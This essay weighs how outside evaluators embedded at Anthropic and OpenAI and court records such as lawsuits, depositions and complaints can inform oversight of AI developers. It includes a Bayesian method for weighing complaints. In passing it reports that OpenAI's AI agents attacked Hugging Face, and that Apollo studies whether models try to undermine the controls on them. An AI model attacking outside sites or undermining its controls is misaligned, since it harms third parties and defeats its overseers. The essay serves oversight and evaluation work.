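In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic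 gave up its veto over what they publish. The company can still require some redactions.

METR lacks the legal authority that bank supervisors have. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No", partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. The point about access seems stronger, because nothing stops a company from ending an arrangement that has become embarrassing. Friendly evaluators would be expected to go easy on the company, and "far from adequate" is not a lenient judgment.

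Altman had promised employee-like access at OpenAI too, after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes a more modest arrangement with four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), each with an agreed scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms for its review of OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. They can read models' raw reasoning and many records from earlier training and test runs, and they can examine at least one unreleased OpenAI model. Transluce takes no payment and states that this is not comparable to employee-like access.

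OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results, however alarming, about models that only OpenAI uses internally. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. At least on the subjects Transluce was allowed to study, this is a real improvement on 2023, when the directors relied on Altman for their information.

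Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the organization's right to explain its own limits publicly as essential. Apollo soon used that right, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not reach a definitive finding.

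Critics had already objected to the restrictions on talking to staff. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said, "Nobody has access to internal Slack." OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge.

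The lawsuits suggest that these restrictions matter a lot. Much of the most useful evidence was informal, including texts between Kalanick and Levandowski, Gruendel's alleged Slack warning, and Murati's discovery that Altman and Kwon had given her different accounts. An assessor who sees the test results but not the messages could establish that a review was thorough without learning that an executive had tried to skip it. By contrast, lawyers in Musk v. Altman had plenty of evidence about executives but almost none about tests.

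### How the sources compare

| Source | Power to compel | Subject covered | Speed | Independence | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret suit (Waymo v. Uber) | Subpoenas and depositions, limited to the claims | Who took which files; motives | About a year | Each side is partisan; the judge is neutral | Exhibits and testimony that a party chose to use |
| Injury suit (Benavides v. Tesla) | The same, but for the product's safety | One crash and the design behind it | Six years from crash to verdict | Each side is partisan; judge and jury are neutral | Trial evidence; often nothing after a settlement |
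| NTSB (Uber) | Subpoenas; cannot order changes | Causes of a crash, including safety culture | 20 months | High | Full report, which damages suits cannot use |
| Regulators (Cruise) | Permits, reporting orders and fines | Compliance and honesty with officials | Three weeks to suspend; a year to fine | High, though they depend on company reports | Orders and settlements |
| Federal prosecutors (Cruise) | Grand jury subpoenas and search warrants | Whether a report was criminally false | 13 months | High | Admitted facts, in negotiated wording |
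| Company's law firm (Cruise) | None beyond the employer's authority over staff | Whatever the client asks about | Under four months | Low; the company pays | Only what the company releases |
| Company's own reports (Anthropic) | None needed | Incidents the company finds and chooses to disclose | Weeks to many months | None | The company's selection |
| METR at Anthropic | None; Anthropic can end access | Risk arguments, monitoring and the pace of research | Under three months after the risk report | Moderate; social ties, but critical findings | Conclusions, with much of the key evidence redacted in November |
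| Pilot assessors at OpenAI | None; OpenAI decides on each request | Agreed parts of testing and monitoring | Six weeks to four months | Moderate; OpenAI sets the scope | Reports due later; in Transluce's case, nothing on internal-only models |

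## How much weight a court record can bear in oversight

Accident investigators and embedded assessors have not examined most AI developers, so a regulator, board member or insurer who wants to know how one of them operates may have little to read besides court filings. Legal scholars have argued for decades that lawsuits reveal information about companies that outsiders could not otherwise get. They have good examples, but much less evidence of how often this happens.

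### The scholarly case for lawsuits

Wagner (2006) argued in *When All Else Fails* that tort suits, which seek money for injuries, are sometimes the only way to make products safer, because manufacturers can conceal the information others need to judge the risk. According to Schwartz (2015) in *Introspection Through Litigation*, Wagner relied on suits over guns and breast implants, which uncovered previously unknown information that helped regulators. An agency may lack the authority or motivation to obtain such information, while a plaintiff's lawyer earns money by finding it.

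This problem is severe for AI regulators. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that they cannot independently determine which systems a developer uses internally or what those systems can do. A regulator may be unable to demand the facts that would bring a developer under a law, such as how much computing power the developer used in training, until it has shown that the law applies.

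In *Discovery as Regulation*, Zambrano (2020) compares discovery to the subpoena power of agencies such as the SEC. Congress left private plaintiffs to enforce many important statutes, including those on job discrimination and antitrust, and those plaintiffs need a similar tool. On this view, discovery can be worthwhile even when the plaintiff loses. Shareholders who sued Disney's board over executive pay obtained more than 9,000 pages of transcripts and records. The court found no liability, but Zambrano says the disclosures forced the board to dismiss the chief executive and reform how it governed the company.

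In another of Zambrano's examples, a former lifeguard sued the city of Boca Raton for sexual harassment. Discovery showed that the city had not publicized its harassment policy to employees or kept track of supervisors' behavior, and employers elsewhere then rewrote their policies. So discovery can expose a missing safeguard if the legal claim depends on it, but Waymo's claims about lidar did not depend on whether Uber had a safety plan.

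Zambrano's argument does not directly cover the crash cases or the ChatGPT cases, which are tort suits. It rests on Congress's choice to let private people enforce particular statutes, and Zambrano leaves tort suits, which mostly arise under state law, to later research. Zambrano does think that large tort cases have similar effects, and cites the hundreds of internal Monsanto emails that plaintiffs' lawyers publicized in their suits over the weedkiller Roundup.

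Schwartz asked what organizations learn from the suits against them, drawing mainly on research into police departments and hospitals. Leaders of large organizations often do not know what front-line staff know, and may first learn of a problem from a complaint. One hospital that tracked its lawsuits found a cluster of cases involving blood clots in the lungs and changed its procedures. A police department found that officers on one station's night shift had given several people head injuries. After retraining and closer supervision, those officers struck fewer people in the head.

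Sometimes the organization has the evidence but has never analyzed it. In a suit over violence by jail guards, the plaintiffs' experts read thousands of the jail system's reports and found that guards repeatedly used force in isolated areas and often hit prisoners in the face unnecessarily. The jail system had counted the incidents but had not looked for such patterns. Tesla's lost recording of the Benavides crash may be a similar case, if its engineers really did not know they had it.

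Most hospitals that Schwartz studied made some effort to learn from lawsuits, but few police departments did. An overseer could ask which people at an AI developer read the complaints against it, and what the company has changed as a result. A company that cannot answer is probably not using information it has already paid its lawyers to collect.

*Reputation Through Litigation* (Shapira, 2016) describes lawsuits and official investigations as a source of second opinions. When bad news about a company breaks, customers and investors react before they know much. Litigation can later show what top managers knew, when they knew it, and whether the problem was an isolated mistake. The study combined existing statistics and case studies with interviews of litigators, business journalists and crisis consultants. It also found that information gets distorted between the courtroom and the public,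 partly because companies put out distractions and reporters choose what to emphasize.

This evidence shows that lawsuits can produce valuable information, but not how often they do, because it consists largely of selected examples, and a search for successes would find some even if they were rare. Schwartz admits being unable to calculate how much lawsuits have improved performance. Zambrano concedes that it may be impossible to measure whether the system produces the right amount of discovery.

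There is also a serious case against relying on lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) calculate that, on average, moving one dollar to the victim of a product accident costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. They conclude that product liability is often not worth having, especially where market forces and regulation are already strong. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly estimates that victims receive roughly half of what defendants pay. It argues that tort law has a vital role in dealing with technologies such as consumer robots and self-driving cars, but is a weak way to govern how companies develop frontier models.

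These objections are mostly about whether society should pay for the suits, but an overseer who reads the file afterwards gets the information almost free. Polinsky and Shavell's condition about strong regulation also fits cars much better than AI models, which companies can release without federal approval.

### What studies of AI cases have found

*Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 559 federal court opinions in which AI mattered to the dispute. In 217 of them, AI was only a tool used in the legal process, as when a party filed a document written by a chatbot. Another 135 concerned intellectual property, and only 38 concerned harmful conduct such as negligence.

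The researchers compared these opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. About 26 percent of the incidents involved safety problems, failures or limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the court opinions. One reason they give is that near misses rarely lead to lawsuits.

The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. A suit over a system that failed and injured someone would count as harmful conduct, so the court data may include some safety failures in that category. The search also relied on the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and an opinion about Autopilot may use neither. It didn't cover state cases such as Kim's and the Raine family's. Still, anyone who judged the risks of AI from federal opinions would think copying was a much bigger problem than malfunction.

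*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how companies resist handing over evidence. It describes a trap in which a plaintiff cannot justify a request without details of the system that only the company has. xAI had this problem when it sued OpenAI, although its suit failed before discovery rather than during it.

Their clearest numbers are for TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence. They found 24 proceedings in which someone contested access to its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one refusal, a California court relied partly on published studies of the program's accuracy. A New Jersey court that ordered disclosure noticed that the developer had written six of the seven studies it was considering.

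An earlier case also helped the New Jersey defendant. A federal judge had ordered disclosure of the code for a different DNA program, and an audit had revealed an undocumented design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Without that order, the defendant would have had a much weaker argument for inspecting TrueAllele. A disclosure in one lawsuit can therefore help people in later ones, unless a protective order keeps it from them.

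TrueAllele is an imperfect comparison because the people who wanted the code in these two cases were criminal defendants, and civil plaintiffs have broader rights to discovery. But the question of who wrote the accuracy studies also applies to AI developers, since most public evidence about how a model performed in safety tests comes from the company that built it. An overseer should not treat a company's own safety report as an independent answer to an allegation in a complaint.

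### Which disputes leave a record

Most people who suffer harm never sue. Schwartz collects several estimates:

| Group | Share that led to a claim or lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Vehicle injuries | 44 percent |
| Victims of medical malpractice, in one study | 10 percent |
| Work injuries | 7 percent |
| Medical negligence, in another study | Probably under 2 percent |
| People who thought police had used force on them improperly | 1.3 percent |

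The figures are decades old and come from different methods, but if the gap between them holds for new technology, someone hit by a robotaxi is far more likely to sue than someone injured by a robot at work. A court record with many car cases and few robot cases would then be weak evidence of which machines are more dangerous.

Few disputes that reach court go to trial. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) used a trial rate of about 1 percent for the United States and inferred that nearly all the other cases settled. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) put the settlement rate lower, at around two thirds, because judges end many cases by ruling on motions.

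Priest and Klein's lasting contribution was to explain why the tried cases are not typical. In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the case goes to trial if

P(plaintiff) − P(defendant) > (C − S) / J

Here P(plaintiff) and P(defendant) are the two sides' estimates, C is their combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the damages at stake. When a trial would cost the two sides $2 million more than a settlement and $10 million is at stake, they will go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

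Klerman and Lee show how such differences arise. If the facts are close to the legal line, a modest disagreement about them might lead the plaintiff to expect a 50 percent chance of winning and the defendant to put it at 16 percent. The case goes to trial because of that 34-point gap. If the plaintiff's case is hopeless, the same disagreement might produce estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 percent, which are close enough for the parties to settle. They also settle when the defendant is obviously at fault, because their estimates are again close.

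Trials are a poor way to learn about the worst conduct, because a company that expects to lose badly has a strong reason to settle. The best direct evidence for this comes from a study, described by Klerman and Lee, in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files, including those of settled cases. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 percent ended in a trial, compared with 23 percent of the claims that did not involve one.

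The direction of the difference between tried and settled cases varies, however. Among private criminal prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, defendants were guilty in 82 percent of the litigated cases and only 37 percent of the settled ones. A study of New York City injury cases found little or no difference in value between cases that settled and cases that went to trial. Nobody seems to have done similar work on AI companies, so an overseer should assume that tried cases are unusual, but not that they are the best or the worst.

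Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of the cases tried, whatever the legal standard. Later research has only modestly supported that prediction.

### Chosen exhibits, hindsight and cost

Lawyers also shape the record by choosing what goes into it. Schwartz notes that they may exaggerate in a complaint, fail to ask a witness the critical question, or present evidence misleadingly in a brief. The system relies on an equally capable opponent to correct this. When one side has much more money or skill, the record may favor that side regardless of who is right.

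Hindsight also distorts the record. People who know an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Robbie Miller's email about Uber's damaged test cars looks prophetic because one of those cars killed someone five days later. Other employees may have sent equally alarming emails about problems that came to nothing, which no reporter had a reason to publish. An overseer can partly correct for this by asking a company for every serious safety warning from a given period and what followed each one. If most were false alarms, ignoring one is less damning.

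The size of an award is also a poor guide to misconduct. Schwartz explains that compensation depends more on how badly the plaintiff was hurt than on how badly the defendant behaved. Hospitals and police departments that study their lawsuits tend to distrust payouts for this reason. Punitive damages are supposed to reflect the defendant's conduct, but they still require an injury.

The studies that Zambrano summarizes suggest that the cost of discovery is modest in most cases, although critics have complained about it for decades. More than half of federal civil cases involve little or no discovery. For defendants, the median cost of discovery is 3.3 percent of the amount at stake. Fewer than 5 percent of cases have high discovery costs, which can reach 32 percent or more of the amount at stake.

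An ordinary lawsuit produces few internal documents, and most of the revealing material comes from a small number of expensive cases. Waymo and Musk could afford to keep demanding evidence, but most fired engineers cannot. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) says that people fill the gaps in their knowledge of discovery with a few memorable examples. Readers of AI litigation, including overseers, could easily make the same mistake, because most of the quotations come from a handful of famous cases.

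The threat of disclosure might also make companies write less down. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. This is plausible, but the evidence from medicine is weaker than many people assume. Schwartz cites a review that found no research testing the popular belief that malpractice suits lead clinicians to hide mistakes. In earlier work, Schwartz found that lawsuits do not necessarily stop hospital staff from discussing errors openly.

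### What a complaint, or silence, should change

An overseer can use probability to decide how much weight to give an untested complaint. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a company bypassed a required safety step. Suppose 10 percent of companies that bypass the step face a complaint about it, as do 2 percent of companies that follow the rules. These numbers are hypothetical.

Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 bypassed the step and 30 of those face a complaint. The other 700 did nothing wrong, but 14 of them face a complaint too. So 30 of the 44 complaints are true, or about 68 percent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

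P(bypassed, given a complaint) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 0.68

If 5 percent of the innocent companies face a complaint instead of 2 percent, there are 35 false complaints and 30 true ones. The probability that a complaint is true then rises only to about 46 percent, so the accusation is more likely false than true.

The calculation depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 5 to 1 in the first version and 2 to 1 in the second. So an overseer should think hard about how easily this particular complaint could have arisen if the company had done nothing wrong. A false complaint is more likely if the plaintiff can gain a lot from publicity, and less likely if the claims are specific and the company could disprove them from its own records, like Gruendel's about his Slack messages.

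Silence is much weaker evidence. In the first version, 956 companies face no complaint, and 270 of them bypassed the step anyway. The absence of a complaint therefore lowers the probability from 30 percent only to about 28 percent. Other assumptions give different results:

| Complaint rate if the company bypassed the step | Complaint rate if it did not | Probability after a complaint | Probability after silence |
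|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 percent | 68 percent | 28 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 46 percent | 29 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.4 percent | 68 percent | 30 percent |
| 44 percent | 2 percent | 90 percent | 20 percent |

The third row uses a rate close to the lower estimate for medical negligence, and at that rate an absence of lawsuits means almost nothing. The last row uses the rate for vehicle injuries, which makes an absence of lawsuits moderately reassuring. A clean court record is therefore more reassuring about a robotaxi company whose cars have been in many collisions with the public than about a laboratory that tests models in private.

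Agreements that discourage former employees from speaking, and clauses that send disputes to arbitration, make poor safety practices less likely to appear in court records. A company that uses both can have a clean record whether or not its safety practices are good, so an overseer should ask about those contracts before treating a clean record as evidence of safety.

According to the blog Baseline Scenario, unaffiliated doctors who reviewed real malpractice suits found errors in 63 percent and some evidence of error in another 17 percent. The 63 percent figure is close to the example's 68 percent only by coincidence, and suits against AI companies could be much better or much worse founded.

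A second complaint strengthens an accusation only if it rests on separate evidence. With the first set of rates, two independent complaints would raise the probability to about 91 percent. If the second lawyer copied the accusation from the first complaint or from the same news article, the probability should stay at 68 percent. The later ChatGPT complaints that repeat the claim about a single week of testing should probably add very little.

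### How long four disclosures took

Court records also arrive late, as Schwartz acknowledges. The measured delay depends on the starting event, so the table lists that event for each case.

| Disclosure | Starting point | When it became public | Delay | What it was by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Jacobs letter | Jacobs's lawyer sent it to Uber on May 5, 2017 | Jacobs testified about it on November 28, 2017 | Almost 7 months | Allegations, some of which Jacobs repeated under oath and one of which he disowned |
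| Gruendel's claims about Figure | He tested the robot's force on about July 28, 2025 | He sued on November 21, 2025 | Almost 4 months | Untested allegation |
| Kim's claims about xAI | He sent his report on bias in August 2025 | He sued on June 9, 2026 | 9 to 10 months | Untested allegation |
| Murati's account of the safety review | Altman spoke to her no later than November 2023 | Jurors saw her deposition on May 6, 2026 | At least 29 months | Sworn testimony |

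Most of these counts are too low. Gruendel says he found serious problems in his first week, 13 months before he sued. Kim says he warned about weapons 17 months before he sued. The Jacobs letter described conduct that took place before anyone wrote it down.

In these four cases, the only disclosure that began as sworn testimony took the longest to emerge, and the two lawsuits filed soonest after the events produced only allegations. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because anyone can file a complaint within weeks, while lawyers can't take testimony until discovery. An overseer who wants to act early will so usually have to rely on weaker evidence.

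Evidence about how executives treat a safety review goes out of date more slowly than evidence about a model's performance. By the time jurors heard about GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI had moved on to later models, so test results for that model would have been of little practical use, but Altman still ran the company.

### How to grade a claim from a court file

Before relying on a claim from a court file, an overseer can ask six questions:

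1. **What kind of record is it?** Find the original document. A news report may not make clear whether a sentence comes from a complaint, an email, a deposition or a ruling.
2. **Does the source know it firsthand?** A witness can know what a colleague said without knowing whether it was true.
3. **Has anyone tested it?** Check whether an opposing lawyer questioned the witness, and whether a judge or jury decided this exact point.
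4. **Does anything independent support it?** Trace each supporting source back to its origin, and count two accounts from the same person or article as one.
5. **What did the other side say?** Look for a specific denial, an admission, or a statement that the company does not know.
6. **What is missing?** Name the document or witness that could settle the matter, and find out whether it is sealed, lost or simply not yet requested.

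The table applies these questions to a strong claim about Tesla and a weak one about OpenAI.

| Question | Tesla filmed its 2016 self-driving video on a route it had mapped in advance | Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of record | Deposition | Complaint |
| Firsthand | Yes; Elluswamy worked on the Autopilot team at the time | No; the lawyers name no witness |
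| Tested | Partly; lawyers questioned him under oath, but the case settled before trial | No |
| Independent support | Employees had told The New York Times about the route | Press interviews support a rushed schedule, but not the claim that Altman overruled anyone |
| Other side | The witness was Tesla's own director, who said that the video showed what Tesla could build | OpenAI denied cutting corners and has reportedly denied the complaint as a whole |
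| Missing | The redacted parts of the transcript and records of the failed runs | Altman's messages, the original test schedule and testimony from the staff |

An overseer can treat the claim about Tesla as established for most purposes, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about the software in Tesla's cars today.

The claim about Altman is strong enough to justify asking questions, but too weak to state confidently in a report. An overseer with access to OpenAI could ask for the dated test schedule and speak to the people who ran the tests, which would take little effort and harm nobody if the accusation turned out to be false. A 46 percent chance that a company bypassed a safety step is ample reason for those requests, but far too low to justify a penalty.

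Cen and colleagues argue that if a company refuses one form of access, another can often replace it. Someone who cannot examine a model's internals, for example, might learn as much by sending it many queries and studying user logs. That would work for a claim about how a model behaves, but only messages and witnesses can settle a claim about what Altman told his staff.

Schwartz suggests that when a claim holds up, the overseer can also check whether the company's own reporting system had recorded the problem before the lawsuit. If it had, the overseer can ask why managers did not act. If it had not, the system probably misses other problems too, including some that no one will ever sue over.
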